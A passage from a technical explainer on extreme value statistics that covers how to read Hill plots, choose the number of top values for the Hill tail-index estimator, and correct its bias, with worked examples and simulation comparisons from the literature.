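When ρ = 0, the tail beyond the threshold is, to this order of approximation, exactly a Pareto tail with index γ + A(t). The log-ratios could therefore easily pass a check for being exponential while H estimates γ + A(t) instead of γ. Correction methods estimate the bias from the curvature that a negative ρ gives the tail on a log-log plot, and this approximation has no such curvature.

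*Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* gives an example with γ = 1, in which the exceedance probability is e·log(x)/x for x above e and the rate function is A(t) = 1/log t. The exact average of H above a threshold u is 1 + 1/log u. With k = 30, this average is 1.13 for a sample of 3,000, 1.07 for 3 million and 1.04 for 3 billion, so a million times more data reduces the bias by a factor of about three. The bias formula also becomes accurate slowly. At n/k = 100 it gives 0.22, while the true bias is 0.13.

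Theoretical guarantees are also weaker when ρ = 0. For negative ρ, Gösgens and colleagues can describe the probability of any error in H that tends to zero more slowly than both |A(n/k)| and 1/√k. For ρ = 0, their proof covers only errors larger than a fractional power of |A|, because log x has no upper limit and the approximation can fail for the largest values.

*Adaptive tail index estimation* (Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri, 2025) avoids second-order conditions, which it describes as difficult to verify, and assumes only regular variation. It bounds the error of H by the sum of a random part and a bias part. The random part shrinks as k grows and has an explicit formula, apart from a factor of γ. The bias part never shrinks as k grows, and it goes to zero as k/n does. The bound holds for all regularly varying tails, including those with ρ = 0, but it doesn't give a numerical value for the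 bias at k = 30.

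## How should a Hill plot be read?

A Hill plot graphs the estimate H against k, for every k from 1 to n − 1. In much of the finance and physics literature, the vertical axis is 1/H instead. The usual way to read the plot is to find a stable stretch of the curve and take its height as the estimate of γ, as described in *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000).

People look for a flat stretch because random error makes the curve jump about at small k and bias makes it drift at larger k. If both errors are small over some range of k, the curve should be level there, at a height near γ. The estimator has no bias on exact Pareto data, so the curve settles down as k grows. Drees and colleagues show this with 5,000 Pareto values, and their plot of Danish fire insurance claims is also easy to read.

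Most plots are less helpful. Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant (2019), in *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes*, note that a stable part is often absent or hard to find, and that plots of some insurance data have more than one. Even when a plot has one clear stable part, that part is weak evidence.

### Neighbouring estimates share their data

For exact Pareto data, the scaled spacings Z1, Z2, … are independent and each has variance γ². If k is smaller than m, the two estimates are

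H at k = (Z1 + … + Zk)/k, and H at m = (Z1 + … + Zm)/m.

Only the first k spacings appear in both, so the covariance is k·γ²/(k·m) = γ²/m. The standard deviations are γ/√k and γ/√m. Dividing the covariance by their product gives

correlation = √(k/m).

The correlation between Hill estimates is 0.87 for k = 30 and k = 40, 0.71 for 30 and 60, and still 0.32 for 30 and 300. When one estimate is too high or too low by chance, nearby estimates therefore tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose γ is 0.5 but H is 0.6 at k = 60. The 60 spacings are interchangeable, so the expected value of H at k = 30 in such a sample is also 0.6, and the curve will tend to stay near the wrong value.

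The curve also gets smoother towards the right, whatever the tail looks like. The change in H between k and m has a standard deviation of γ·√(1/k − 1/m). With γ = 0.5, that is 0.065 between 30 and 60 but only 0.009 between 300 and 330. The bias tends to be largest where the plot looks smoothest.

It is fairer to compare non-overlapping blocks of spacings. The average of the spacings ranked 31 to 60 is 2·H(60) − H(30), so two points on the plot are enough to calculate it. If H is 0.5 at k = 30 and 0.6 at k = 60, the second block averages 0.7. This rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may be chance, because with γ = 0.5 two independent blocks of thirty differ by 0.2 or more in roughly one sample in eight.

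### Plateaus at the wrong height

A plateau can also be at the wrong height for reasons other than chance. Stable laws are the possible limiting distributions of rescaled sums of independent values, and those with a tail exponent α below 2 have power-law tails and infinite variance. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated 10,000 values from a symmetric stable law with α = 1.8 (γ = 0.56). The plot of 1/H was close to 1.8 only for k below 50. It levelled off at about 2.85 (γ = 0.35) between k = 200 and k = 400. A published algorithm for choosing k picked the same range.

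Someone who trusted the plateau would wrongly conclude that the variance is finite and expect a value 100 times rarer to be 5 times as large, when it is really 13 times as large. Researchers had been using exponents around 3 to reject stable laws as a model of asset returns. Weron's simulation undermines that argument, since a stable law with α = 1.8 can produce the same estimate.

A stable law with α near 2 looks much like a normal distribution around its centre. Further out there is a long intermediate range where the tail falls faster than its eventual power law. As k grows, 1/H starts near 1.8, rises as values from this range are included, and falls again once values from the centre are included too. The plateau is the top of this curve, where 1/H changes little with k because any smooth curve is nearly level around its highest point.

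For a stable law, H can be biased even at small k, although the slowly varying factor L tends to a constant. Resnick (1997), in *Heavy Tail Modeling and Teletraffic Data*, warns that the leftover term "may look innocent and harmless but can wreak havoc". For α = 1.8, ρ is −1 but β is about −41, so H is already about 10% too low at k = 50 in a sample of 10,000.

More data did not remove the false plateau. In Weron's sample of a million values, the first 10% of the plot still had a flat region at a similar height. The correct value was visible only when he magnified the far left, where k was at most 400, or 0.04% of the sample. With α = 1.95, no k gave the correct value in either sample. The plateau for 10,000 values was at 4.4 to 4.6.

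A slow drift can also look like a plateau. Bladt and colleagues simulated 1,000 values from a log-gamma distribution (the logarithm of X has a gamma distribution) with γ = 1 and ρ = 0. The Hill plot looked stable up to a k of about 500, but they describe the bias there as large. In large samples, H averages 1.11 from the top 10% of values and 1.21 from the top half, so multiplying k by five raises the estimate by only 0.10.

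### Hill horror plots

Nuyts (2010), in *Inference about the tail of a Distribution*, uses the name "Hill horror plots" for the estimator's bad results in general. The name is associated above all with Resnick and with the 1997 textbook *Modelling Extremal Events* by Paul Embrechts, Claudia Klüppelberg and Thomas Mikosch. The textbook's example has the exceedance probability

1 − F(x) = 1/(x·log x),

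for which γ = 1. The extra logarithm makes the tail fall slightly faster than 1/x at every level, and the difference fades extremely slowly. In a large sample, H averages 0.70 from the top 10% and 0.80 from the top 1%. With k fixed at 30, it averages 0.80 for 3,000 values and still only 0.94 for 3 billion. The curve therefore lies below the true value almost everywhere, and nothing in its shape points to 1. Putting the logarithm in the numerator, as in the earlier example e·log(x)/x, makes H too high instead.

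No way of reading a Hill plot can fully solve this problem, because no finite sample can establish that a tail is regularly varying. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, therefore recommend computing several consistent estimators and checking whether they agree. This is sensible, but estimators that use the same top values can agree and still be wrong.

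### A logarithmic axis

Cătălin Stărică suggested plotting H against the logarithm of k. In this altHill plot, the horizontal position θ runs from 0 to 1, and the height is H at k equal to n^θ rounded up. It contains the same estimates as the ordinary plot but gives more room to small k. With 3,000 values, the estimates for k up to 30 take up 1% of the width of an ordinary plot and 42% of an altHill plot.

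On a logarithmic axis, equally spaced points are also equally correlated, because the correlation formula √(k/m) depends only on the ratio of k to m. This removes the extra smoothness that appears on the right-hand side of a linear axis, where each step in k is relatively small.

Drees and colleagues compared the ordinary Hill plot with the altHill plot by the share of each plot's width over which the curve stays close to γ. Close means within a band around γ that narrows, as n grows, at the same rate as the error of the best Hill estimate. If the tail satisfies the second-order condition with ρ < 0, both shares shrink, but the ordinary plot's share shrinks much faster. For ρ = −1 it falls roughly like n^(−1/3), compared with 1/log n for the altHill plot. The theorem leaves out the far right of both plots, where H depends on more than the tail of the distribution.

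For exact Pareto data the ordinary plot is better, because the best estimates are at the far right, which the altHill plot's logarithmic axis squeezes together. As the sample grows, a lasting share of the ordinary plot's width stays within the band around γ, while almost all of the altHill plot falls outside it. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so Drees and colleagues recommend drawing both plots.

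Their examples show how large the difference can be. For 5,000 values from a stable law with γ = 5, they joke that a reader would have to be "paranormal" to find the true value on the ordinary plot. For times between packets on a computer network, the ordinary plot was uninformative, while the altHill plot made a tail exponent of about 1.1 plausible.

Drees and colleagues also turned the search for a plateau into a formula, so its accuracy can be measured. The formula picks the value that the altHill plot stays within 1.5 estimated standard deviations of for longest. They tried it on samples of 100 to 1,000 values and compared its root mean squared error with that of the Hill estimator at the best fixed k. The error was 3% to 44% larger for the Cauchy and Fréchet distributions, about 40% to 50% larger for Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, and 2.4 to 3.1 times as large for Pareto data.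 This is a harsh comparison, because finding the best k requires knowing the distribution. For Student's t, however, the Hill estimator already does badly even at the best k, and the formula's error is larger still.

### Smoothing the curve

Resnick and Stărică (1997), in *Smoothing the Hill Estimator*, average neighbouring estimates, which lowers the asymptotic variance and makes the result depend less on k. The usual formula for this smooHill estimator, with a whole number u that is typically 2 or 3, is

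smooHill(k) = [H(k+1) + H(k+2) + … + H(uk)] / ((u − 1)·k).

With k = 30 and u = 2, the smoothed estimate is the average of the Hill estimates from k = 31 to k = 60. For Pareto data with γ = 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.071, compared with 0.091 for the plain Hill estimate at k = 30. But the smoothed estimate uses the top 61 values, and the plain Hill estimate from the same values, at k = 60, has a standard deviation of 0.065. Smoothing also brings in the bias at larger k. When ρ = −1, the bias is proportional to k, so the smoothed estimate has about 1.5 times the bias of the plain estimate at k = 30.

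Smoothing makes a jagged plot easier to read and may make a trend clearer. But a flat smoothed curve is even weaker evidence than a flat unsmoothed one, because averaging removes much of the variation.

### Trimmed Hill plots

An ordinary Hill plot changes two things whenever k increases: it adds a value to the average and it lowers the threshold. Bladt and colleagues separate the two. They fix the threshold at X(k+1) and average only the b largest log-ratios:

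T(b, k) = (1/b) × [log(X(1)/X(k+1)) + … + log(X(b)/X(k+1))] / [1 + 1/(b+1) + … + 1/k].

The divisor is needed because the b largest values lie further above the threshold than the average value does. For exact Pareto data, it gives T(b, k) a mean of γ for every b. When b = k the divisor is 1 and the result is the ordinary Hill estimate. For the six invented values used earlier (50, 20, 18, 12, 11 and 10), the two methods give:

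| Values averaged | Hill estimate | Lower-trimmed estimate, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A lower-trimmed Hill plot draws one such curve for each of several thresholds. If the tail is Pareto above a threshold, the curve for that threshold should be roughly flat, and a slope is easier to see than on a Hill plot because the curve is less noisy. Bladt and colleagues tested this on a sample that switches from one Pareto distribution to another at a known point. The curves became horizontal when the threshold was close to the switch. For Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, the plots correctly showed no good threshold except at the most extreme values. For the log-gamma sample, however, the slopes suggested the same misleading range as the ordinary Hill plot, up to k of about 500.

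In 2019, Bhattacharya and colleagues proposed a trimmed Hill estimator that leaves out the largest k0 values to protect against outliers. It equals the average of the scaled spacings from rank k0 + 1 to rank k. Leaving out the largest value in the invented sample, 50, changes the estimate from 0.63 to 0.56, and it would still be 0.56 if the 50 were a 500. Plotting this estimate against k0 shows how much it depends on a few extreme values.

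### When the axis stops at 30 or 50

A logarithmic axis is not much use if we plot H for the 3,000 risk scores only up to k = 50. Half of the axis would go to k of 7 or less, where the relative standard deviation of H is at least 38%.

The short plot can hide a serious bias. In the earlier Burr example with ρ = −0.25 and γ = 0.37, H averages 0.46 at k = 10, 0.50 at k = 30 and 0.53 at k = 50. All three averages are far too high, but they rise by only about 0.06 from k = 10 to k = 50. For exact Pareto data with γ = 0.5, the random change between the same two points has a standard deviation of 0.14. Random variation can therefore flatten the curve when this bias is present, or make it rise when the bias is absent.

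Other plots are limited by the same shortage of data. Lee and Kim (2017), in *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution*, plot an estimate based on the variance of log(X − u) for the values above a threshold u. If the excesses X − u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, this variance is 1.64 when ξ = 0 and 2.29 when ξ = 0.5. In principle, the plot can therefore indicate that a tail is not a power law, which a Hill plot cannot do. But with thirty values, the sample variance has a standard deviation of at least 0.6, about the difference between the two cases.

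The influence of the largest scores is easier to see. Multiplying the top score by ten adds 2.3/k to every estimate, which is 0.23 at k = 10 and 0.05 at k = 50. A curve that starts high and falls in this way may be high because of one score, and trimming from the top will show whether it is. Sudden jumps are less informative. A 10% gap between the 20th and 21st scores raises H by about 0.07, but with γ = 0.5 we should expect about one spacing that large among the first fifty, even in exact Pareto data.

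The range of H across the plot is not a confidence interval. With γ = 0.5, H typically changes by about 0.06 between k = 30 and k = 50, but the estimate at k = 30 has a standard error of 0.09. Much of that error is common to both estimates, so it shifts this whole part of the plot up or down without changing its shape.

The best remedy is to extend the plot to larger k, which would show the Burr example's estimate rising to 0.69 at k = 300. Someone who kept only the top 50 of the 3,000 scores cannot draw that plot.

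## How many of the largest values should be used?

The usual criterion for choosing k is the mean squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus its squared bias. For a tail in the Hall class, H has variance of about γ²/k and bias of about γβ(n/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing the mean squared error by γ² gives

relative mean squared error ≈ 1/k + β²(k/n)^(−2ρ)/(1 − ρ)².

The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

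−1/k² + (−2ρ)·β²·k^(−2ρ−1)·n^(2ρ)/(1 − ρ)² = 0.

Solving for k gives

k^(1−2ρ) = (1 − ρ)²·n^(−2ρ)/(−2ρβ²).

The tail index γ cancels, so the best k depends only on n, ρ and β. The table gives the best k for β = 1 and the square root of the relative mean squared error at that k.

| ρ | Best k, n = 3,000 | Error | Best k, n = 3 million | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 262 | 8% | 26,207 | 0.8% |
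| −0.5 | 82 | 16% | 2,598 | 2.8% |
| −0.25 | 31 | 31% | 308 | 10% |

The 31% is optimistic. With the exact bias of the Burr distribution, the error at k = 31 is nearer 40%.

A k that is too large causes more error than one that is too small. If the true ρ is −1 and we use 31 values instead of 262, the error rises from 8% to 18%. If the true ρ is −0.25 and we use 262 values instead of 31, H is about 81% too high on average for the Burr distribution.

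The best k also depends on the second-order scale β. With ρ = −1 and n = 3,000, it is 416 for the Fréchet distribution (β = 0.5) and 126 for Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom (β = 3). For the earlier mixture of two Pareto distributions, with β = −9,900, the formula gives a best k of 0.57, so every usable k is too large.

This assumes we know β and ρ. In practice we have to estimate them from the same sample, and they are harder to estimate than γ because they describe small departures from a power law. Estimating them also requires choosing how many top values to use, which is the original problem again. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 selection procedures and conclude that estimates of ρ are typically "far too noisy to be useful".

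### Plugging in estimates of β and ρ

The most direct approach is to estimate β and ρ anyway and put them into the formula. Peter Hall and Alan Welsh published such a rule in 1985. It compares the estimates at three values of k, one small and two larger. The estimate at the small k has little bias, so subtracting it from the other two gives estimates of the bias at the larger values. Since the bias grows like k^(−ρ), the ratio of these two differences gives an estimate of ρ. Their size then gives β, and the formula gives k.

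This works reasonably well without random error. For a Burr distribution with ρ = −1 and n = 3,000, the large-sample averages of H at k = 30, 300 and 600 give an estimated ρ of −1.19. But the average H rises by only about 5% of γ between k = 30 and k = 300, while the random change has a standard deviation of 17% of γ. H would therefore fall in about 39% of samples, giving the estimated bias the wrong sign.

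In simulations by Belzile and Davison, the Hall–Welsh rule behaved erratically when γ was small. It kept more than 15% of the data and tended to overestimate high quantiles.

### The double bootstrap

A bootstrap draws new samples at random, with replacement, from the observed values, and uses the variation between them to estimate an error. Two difficulties arise here. The mean squared error involves the unknown γ, and resamples as large as the original sample do not reproduce the behaviour of the tail correctly. In 2001 Jon Danielsson, Laurens de Haan, Liang Peng and Casper de Vries proposed a procedure that deals with both:

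1. Draw many resamples of size m₁, smaller than n. With n = 3,000, m₁ could be 1,000.
2. For every k in each resample, compute H and also M, the average of the squared log-ratios. Exponential log-ratios with mean γ have a mean square of 2γ², so M − 2H² should be close to zero whatever γ is. Find the k₁ for which the average of (M − 2H²)² is smallest.
3. Repeat with smaller resamples of size m₂ = m₁²/n, here 333, to find k₂.
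4. Calculate k₁²/k₂ and multiply it by a correction factor.

The last step works because the best k grows like c·n^a for some constants c and a. If k₁ = c·m₁^a and k₂ = c·m₂^a, then k₁²/k₂ = c·(m₁²/m₂)^a = c·n^a, which is the value for the full sample, so we don't need to know c or a. The correction factor is needed because the best k for M − 2H² differs from the best k for H. The factor depends on ρ, which we can estimate roughly from log k₁/log m₁.

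The double bootstrap squares k₁, so a k₁ that is 20% too high makes the final k about 44% too high. Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues add in *Tail Index Estimation* (2019) that the quantity to be minimised is often flat and noisy near its minimum. Three of them, Danielsson, de Haan and de Vries, were among the four people who proposed the double bootstrap. Belzile and Davison warn that the procedure can return a k of zero or a k larger than the sample size.

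### Comparing estimates in sequence

A third approach increases k until H has moved further than random error can explain. Holger Drees and Edgar Kaufmann proposed this in 1998. Their rule first looks for the smallest k at which

√i·|H(i) − H(k)| > r for some i below k,

where H(i) is the Hill estimate from the top i values. The factor √i is there because the random error of H(i) is proportional to 1/√i. This first stopping point comes too late to be the best k, so the rule finds a second one with a different r and combines the two with an estimate of ρ.

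Danielsson and colleagues set r to 2.5·n^(1/4) times an initial estimate of γ. With n = 3,000 and γ = 0.5, r is about 9.3, so H(30) and H(k) would have to differ by 1.7 for that comparison to stop the search. This may help explain why the rule failed to return a valid k in around 80% of the cases that Belzile and Davison simulated.

Boucheron and Thomas use a much smaller r and skip the second stage. In the version they illustrate, k passes if

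|H(i) − H(k)| ≤ r·H(i)/√i for every i from 30 up to k, with r = √(2.1·log log n).

The double logarithm is needed because the search makes many comparisons, and the largest of many standardised errors exceeds a typical one. For Hill estimates, the largest standardised error grows roughly like √(2·log log n). With a smaller r, the search would often stop early even for exact Pareto data. For n = 3,000, r is 2.09, which allows H(k) to differ from H(30) by up to 38%.

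Such a wide band allows a large bias. In the earlier Burr example with ρ = −0.25, γ is 0.37 and H averages 0.50 at k = 30. If we apply the rule to the average curve, which has no random error, the rule continues to about k = 275, where H is 0.68. In the simulations by Boucheron and Thomas, the rule's k was about three times the best k for Fréchet distributions and more than ten times the best k for Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom. The resulting error was between 1.4 and 3.6 times the smallest possible error.

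What this rule does have is a guarantee. Suppose that the bias is at most a constant times (n/k)^ρ, for some unknown negative ρ. Boucheron and Thomas prove that, with high probability, the error of a more cautious version is at most a constant times

(log log n / n)^(−ρ/(1−2ρ)).

If we knew ρ, we could remove the log log n factor. Alexandra Carpentier and Arlene Kim showed in 2014 that an estimator that must work for a range of unknown ρ cannot avoid this factor, so the rule achieves the best possible rate.

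The constants make the guarantee useless for the 3,000 risk scores. The cautious version only considers using more than 60·log n of the top values, which is about 480 here. An error bound that holds with probability at least 80% would be larger than γ itself, even if the rule could safely use all 3,000 scores.

### Measuring the distance to the fitted tail

We can also choose the threshold by how well the fitted power law matches the data, instead of by estimating the error of H. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman made this approach popular in 2009, especially for network data. For each possible threshold, their method fits a Pareto distribution to the values above it and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. It then chooses the threshold with the smallest distance.

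Choosing k for the best fit does not necessarily give the most accurate estimate of γ. According to Belzile and Davison, Drees and three co-authors showed in 2020 that the method gives a larger asymptotic mean squared error than the Hill estimator at its best k. The method tends to set the threshold too high, which leaves too few values.

Danielsson and colleagues measure the distance between quantiles instead of probabilities. For each k, the fitted tail implies that the jth largest value will be about the threshold times (k/j)^H. They find the largest absolute difference between these predicted values and the observed ones among the top T values, where T is fixed in advance, and choose the k that makes this difference smallest.

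In practice the very largest values have the most influence on the rule. For the six invented values used earlier, with 10 as the threshold and H = 0.634, the fitted tail predicts 27.7 for the largest value and 17.9 for the second. The observed values are 50 and 20, so the differences are 22.3 and 2.1. Danielsson and colleagues want this emphasis because a small error in a tail probability can mean a large error in the size of a loss, but the largest value is also the noisiest in the sample.

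### A simulation comparison

Danielsson and colleagues compared several rules on 10,000 simulated samples of 10,000 values each, from several heavy-tailed distributions. The table gives their average estimate of the tail exponent α = 1/γ for three of the distributions, with the average k in brackets. The last row uses the k calculated from theory when the distribution is known.

| Rule | Student's t, α = 4 | Stable law, α = 1.7 | Fréchet, α = 4 |
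|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile distance | 3.53 (228) | 1.78 (200) | 3.79 (227) |
| Automated reading of the Hill plot | 3.48 (51) | 1.84 (19) | 3.99 (51) |
| Top 5% | 2.87 (500) | 2.32 (500) | 3.96 (500) |
| Drees–Kaufmann | 2.64 (755) | 2.18 (1,176) | 3.85 (1,501) |
| Double bootstrap | 2.52 (860) | 2.19 (1,154) | 3.87 (1,305) |
| Theoretical best k | 3.58 (78) | 1.84 (74) | 4.05 (928) |

For the Fréchet distribution, the choice of k hardly affects the average estimate, because the bias is small over a wide range of k. For Student's t, the double bootstrap used eleven times the best k. Its average estimate of 2.52 corresponds to a γ of about 0.40, while the true value is 0.25, so a value 100 times rarer would seem to be 6.2 times as large instead of 3.2 times. Both the double bootstrap and the Drees–Kaufmann rule are consistent in theory, but this evidently did not help much with 10,000 values.

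The authors conclude that their quantile-distance rule is the best overall. The averages support this only in part, because they show bias but not the spread of individual estimates. The average for the automated plot reading looks excellent for the Fréchet distribution, but an estimate from 51 values has a relative standard deviation of about 14%, compared with 3% at the best k of 928.

Later simulations disagree about the quantile-distance rule. Belzile and Davison cite a 2025 study by Murphy, Tawn and Varty in which the rule had a high bias and set the threshold too high. In Belzile and Davison's own simulations, which used samples of 2,000 and estimated the 99.9% quantile, the rule had the lowest mean squared error of the Hill-type rules when the extreme value index was below 0.25. A rule based on lower-trimmed Hill estimates did best when the index was 0.5 or more.

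### What the 2026 review recommends

The rules can disagree widely on real data. Belzile and Davison applied them to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua and to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims. The rainfall sample is close in size to the 3,000 risk scores. The last column gives the daily rainfall expected once in 100 years, extrapolated from each fitted tail.

| Rule | k, Danish claims | k, Padua rainfall | H, Padua | 100-year rainfall |
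|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall–Welsh | 19 | 41 | 0.31 | 140 mm |
| Double bootstrap | 1,262 | 28 | 0.24 | 118 mm |
| Drees–Kaufmann | 64 | 1 | 0.29 | 107 mm |
| Clauset–Shalizi–Newman | 1,564 | 167 | 0.32 | 146 mm |
| Quantile distance | 95 | 88 | 0.30 | 134 mm |

The Padua estimates vary less than the values of k, but they all draw on the same top values. Another rule in the review gave k = 548, which led to H = 0.51 and a 100-year rainfall of 348 mm.

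Belzile and Davison found no rule that works best everywhere. They advise against estimating ρ and prefer methods that fix it at a negative value, often −1, or don't use it. Fixing ρ introduces some bias if the value is wrong, but it makes the choice of k more stable. They also suggest using at least about 20 values above the threshold and setting an upper limit on k, for example 1,000. Many rules give very different answers when the search includes values from the middle of the sample.

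Two of the Hill-type methods have been judged competitive. One, by Armelle Guillou and Peter Hall, increases k until a test based on the spacings detects bias. The other, SAMSEE, estimates the mean squared error from smoothed Hill estimates, with ρ fixed at −1. Bootstrap estimates of the error also seemed to work well, but they are slow. The double bootstrap took more than two minutes with 1,000 exceedances.

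More broadly, they advise judging a threshold by the quantity we want to know, usually a high quantile or a small probability, and checking whether its estimate is stable. Most tails change gradually, so they doubt that there is a "correct threshold" to find.

If we have only the top 50 risk scores, the suggested minimum leaves k between 20 and 50. With β = 1, the formula puts the best k inside this range when ρ = −0.25 and far outside it when ρ = −1. The 50 scores give us little help in deciding which case applies.

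### Fixed rules

A fixed rule, such as using the top 5% or the top ten values, avoids the search for the best cutoff, but no single fraction or number suits every tail and sample size. A fixed fraction leaves a bias that more data cannot remove, and the best fraction shrinks as n grows. When ρ = −1 and β = 1, the best fraction is 8.7% for 3,000 values and 0.87% for 3 million.

Using the top 5% can still work well by luck. In a sample of 3,000, that means using 150 values. For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1, this gives an error of about 9%, close to the smallest possible, but with ρ = −0.25, H is about 63% too high on average.

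Always using the top ten values leaves a relative standard deviation of about 32%, however large the sample is. For n = 3,000, ten is the best k if ρ = −1 and |β| is about 134, or if ρ = −0.25 and |β| is about 2.3. Someone who uses the top ten without evidence about the tail is in effect assuming one of the many such combinations of ρ and β.

The choice of k can change a study's conclusion. In 2014, Bryan Kelly and Hao Jiang estimated a monthly tail index from the top 5% of daily losses across US stocks and found that it helped predict market returns. A month contains about 80,000 returns on average, so 5% is about 4,000 values. When Danielsson and colleagues repeated the analysis, the index explained 7.2% of the variation in one-year returns with the 5% rule, but only 0.01% with the quantile-distance rule, which gave a smaller k. This suggests that the predictive power came from moderately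 large losses and not from the extreme tail, though it doesn't prove that the smaller k is right.

### Why ordinary intervals no longer hold

The usual 95% interval for γ is about H ± 1.96·H/√k. It assumes that we chose k before looking at the estimates and that the bias is negligible.

The second assumption fails even if we know the best k. At that k, the squared bias is the variance divided by −2ρ, so the bias is 0.71 standard deviations when ρ = −1 and 1.41 when ρ = −0.25. Under the normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval contains γ about 89% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Minimising the mean squared error allows some bias in order to reduce the variance, but the interval accounts only for the variance.

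Searching for k also makes the reported confidence interval less reliable, even with exact Pareto data, because the interval is calculated as if the analyst had considered only one k. Suppose an analyst calculates H at k = 30 and k = 300 and reports whichever supports a preferred conclusion. Each interval misses γ 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them misses is about 9.5%. If the analyst searches over hundreds of values of k, the chance is higher still.

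An automatic rule removes the analyst's preference, but its choice of k still depends on the random errors in H. For example, a rule that stops at a flat stretch of the Hill plot tends to stop where those errors happen to cancel the drift. Choosing k from a separate set of data would remove this dependence and leave only the bias. Otherwise, the interval has to account for the uncertainty from choosing k, which Belzile and Davison note that analysts often ignore.

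## Can the bias be corrected?

We can try to estimate the bias of the Hill estimator and subtract it, because the trend in the scaled spacings, from the top values down to the threshold, indicates how large the bias is. Estimating this trend from only the top k values makes the estimate of γ much noisier. Using nearly the whole sample adds little noise, but it works only if the middle of the distribution departs from a power law in the same way as the tail does.

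### Fitting a trend to the scaled spacings

Feuerverger and Hall (1999), in *Estimating a Tail Exponent by Modelling Departure from a Pareto Distribution*, and Jan Beirlant with three co-authors in the same year, treated the scaled spacings as data for a regression. In this exponential regression model, the jth scaled spacing is approximately

Z_j = [γ + b·(j/(k+1))^(−ρ)]·E_j,

where the E_j are independent exponential variables with mean 1. This is the formula that explained the drift earlier, but now γ and b are unknowns to be fitted.

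If ρ = −1, the expected value of the spacings is linear in the rank j. The Hill estimator averages the spacings, while the regression fits a line to them and takes its value at j = 0. For example, suppose that the spacings ranked 1 to 15 average 0.45 and those ranked 16 to 30 average 0.55. The Hill estimate is 0.5, but a line through the two averages gives a corrected estimate of about 0.40 at j = 0. This correction could easily be spurious, because the two averages differ by only 0.1, and for exact Pareto data with γ = 0.5 the standard deviation of such a difference is 0.18.

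The height of a fitted line at its edge is always less certain than the average height of the points. For least squares, the variance at the left edge is (γ²/k)·(1 + m²/v) when b is small, where m and v are the mean and variance of the horizontal positions (j/(k+1))^(−ρ). For large k, m is 1/(1 − ρ) and v is ρ²/[(1 − ρ)²(1 − 2ρ)], which gives

variance ≈ (γ²/k)·((1 − ρ)/ρ)².

Caeiro, Gomes and Pestana (2005), in *Direct Reduction of Bias of the Classical Hill Estimator*, give the same variance for a correction that estimates the size of the bias from the top k values but takes ρ from elsewhere. If we also estimate ρ from these k values, as Feuerverger and Hall do, the variance contains (1 − ρ)/ρ to the fourth power instead of the second. The table shows the consequences for k = 30 and γ = 0.5, where the plain Hill estimator has a standard deviation of 0.09.

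| ρ | Variance multiplied by, ρ known | Standard deviation | Variance multiplied by, ρ estimated | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.25 | 0.14 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.18 | 16 | 0.37 |
| −0.5 | 9 | 0.27 | 81 | 0.82 |
| −0.25 | 25 | 0.46 | 625 | 2.3 |

These are large-sample formulas, so the largest entries mean only that the estimate would be useless. Correcting the bias loses the most precision when ρ is close to zero, where the bias is also worst. The positions (j/(k+1))^(−ρ) are then nearly equal for most ranks, so it is hard to tell a larger b from a larger γ in the data.

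Using the top k values differently would probably not reduce the variance added by correcting the bias. In their 2008 comparison, Caeiro and colleagues cite Holger Drees's result that ((1 − ρ)/ρ)² is the smallest possible variance factor, relative to the Hill estimator, for a broad class of estimators that remove the leading bias. With ρ = −1, the regression needs 120 values to match the precision of a Hill estimate from 30, or 480 if it also has to estimate ρ.

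The trend is usually too small to detect from thirty values. For a Burr distribution with γ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and n = 3,000, b is about 0.005, while its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.32. In the earlier Burr example with ρ = −0.25 and γ = 0.37, b is about 0.12 and the standard deviation is about 0.41.

### What the 1999 simulations showed

Feuerverger and Hall write the mean of each spacing as γ·exp(D·(j/n)^(−ρ)), which is always positive, and fit the constants γ, D and ρ by maximum likelihood. They also give a least-squares version based on the logarithms of the spacings, whose estimates have about 64% more variance when the model is right. Neither estimate of γ requires the sample size n, which only changes the value of D, so both can be computed from a list of top scores even if the total number of scores is unknown.

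The parameter ρ was hard to estimate. The likelihood is nearly flat in ρ, and the numerical search sometimes stopped far from the true maximum. In simulations with only moderate curvature, the full fit gave a tail exponent of about half the true value. Fixing ρ, or tying it to γ, worked considerably better in those simulations.

For their main comparison, Feuerverger and Hall drew samples of 20,000 with more strongly curved tails and used the top 250 values. The typical error of the Hill estimator was 1.3 to 3.6 times that of the full likelihood fit. But when they used the best k for the Hill estimator, the two methods had similar errors. They had not looked for the best k for the regression, and they note that its estimate depends less on k.

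Their analysis of Australian community sizes in 1921 shows this stability. They measured how far each community fell below an upper size limit, so very small gaps corresponded to very large values. In one version, Hill's estimate of the exponent rose from 1.9 to 3.5 as the number of communities increased from about 90 to 250, while the likelihood estimate with ρ tied to γ stayed between 1.05 and 1.22.

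### Taking the correction from the rest of the sample

The leading bias of H is γβ(n/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ). The estimator that Caeiro and colleagues proposed in 2005 replaces γ with H in this expression and subtracts the result:

corrected H = H·[1 − β(n/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ)].

For the 3,000 risk scores, H = 0.5 at k = 30. If β = 1 and ρ = −0.25, the estimated bias is 25% of H, and the corrected estimate is 0.37. The next table applies the same correction to the average H for the Burr distribution with these parameters and a true γ of 0.37.

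| k | Average H | Share removed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 45% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 61% | 0.41 |

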